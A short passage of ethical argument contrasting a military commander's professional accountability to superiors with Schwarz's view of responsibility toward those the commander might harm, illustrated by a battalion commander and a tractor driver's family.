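The reply is right that armed forces demand more of officers than obedience to the law. It also gives superiors something they can enforce, unlike Schwarz's broader idea of responsibility. But professional accountability is to superiors, who may have ordered the commander to move faster, while Schwarz is concerned with what commanders owe to those they might harm. If the battalion commander's superiors are satisfied with the number of armoured vehicles destroyed, the commander may have a successful career and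 still owe the tractor driver's family an answer.
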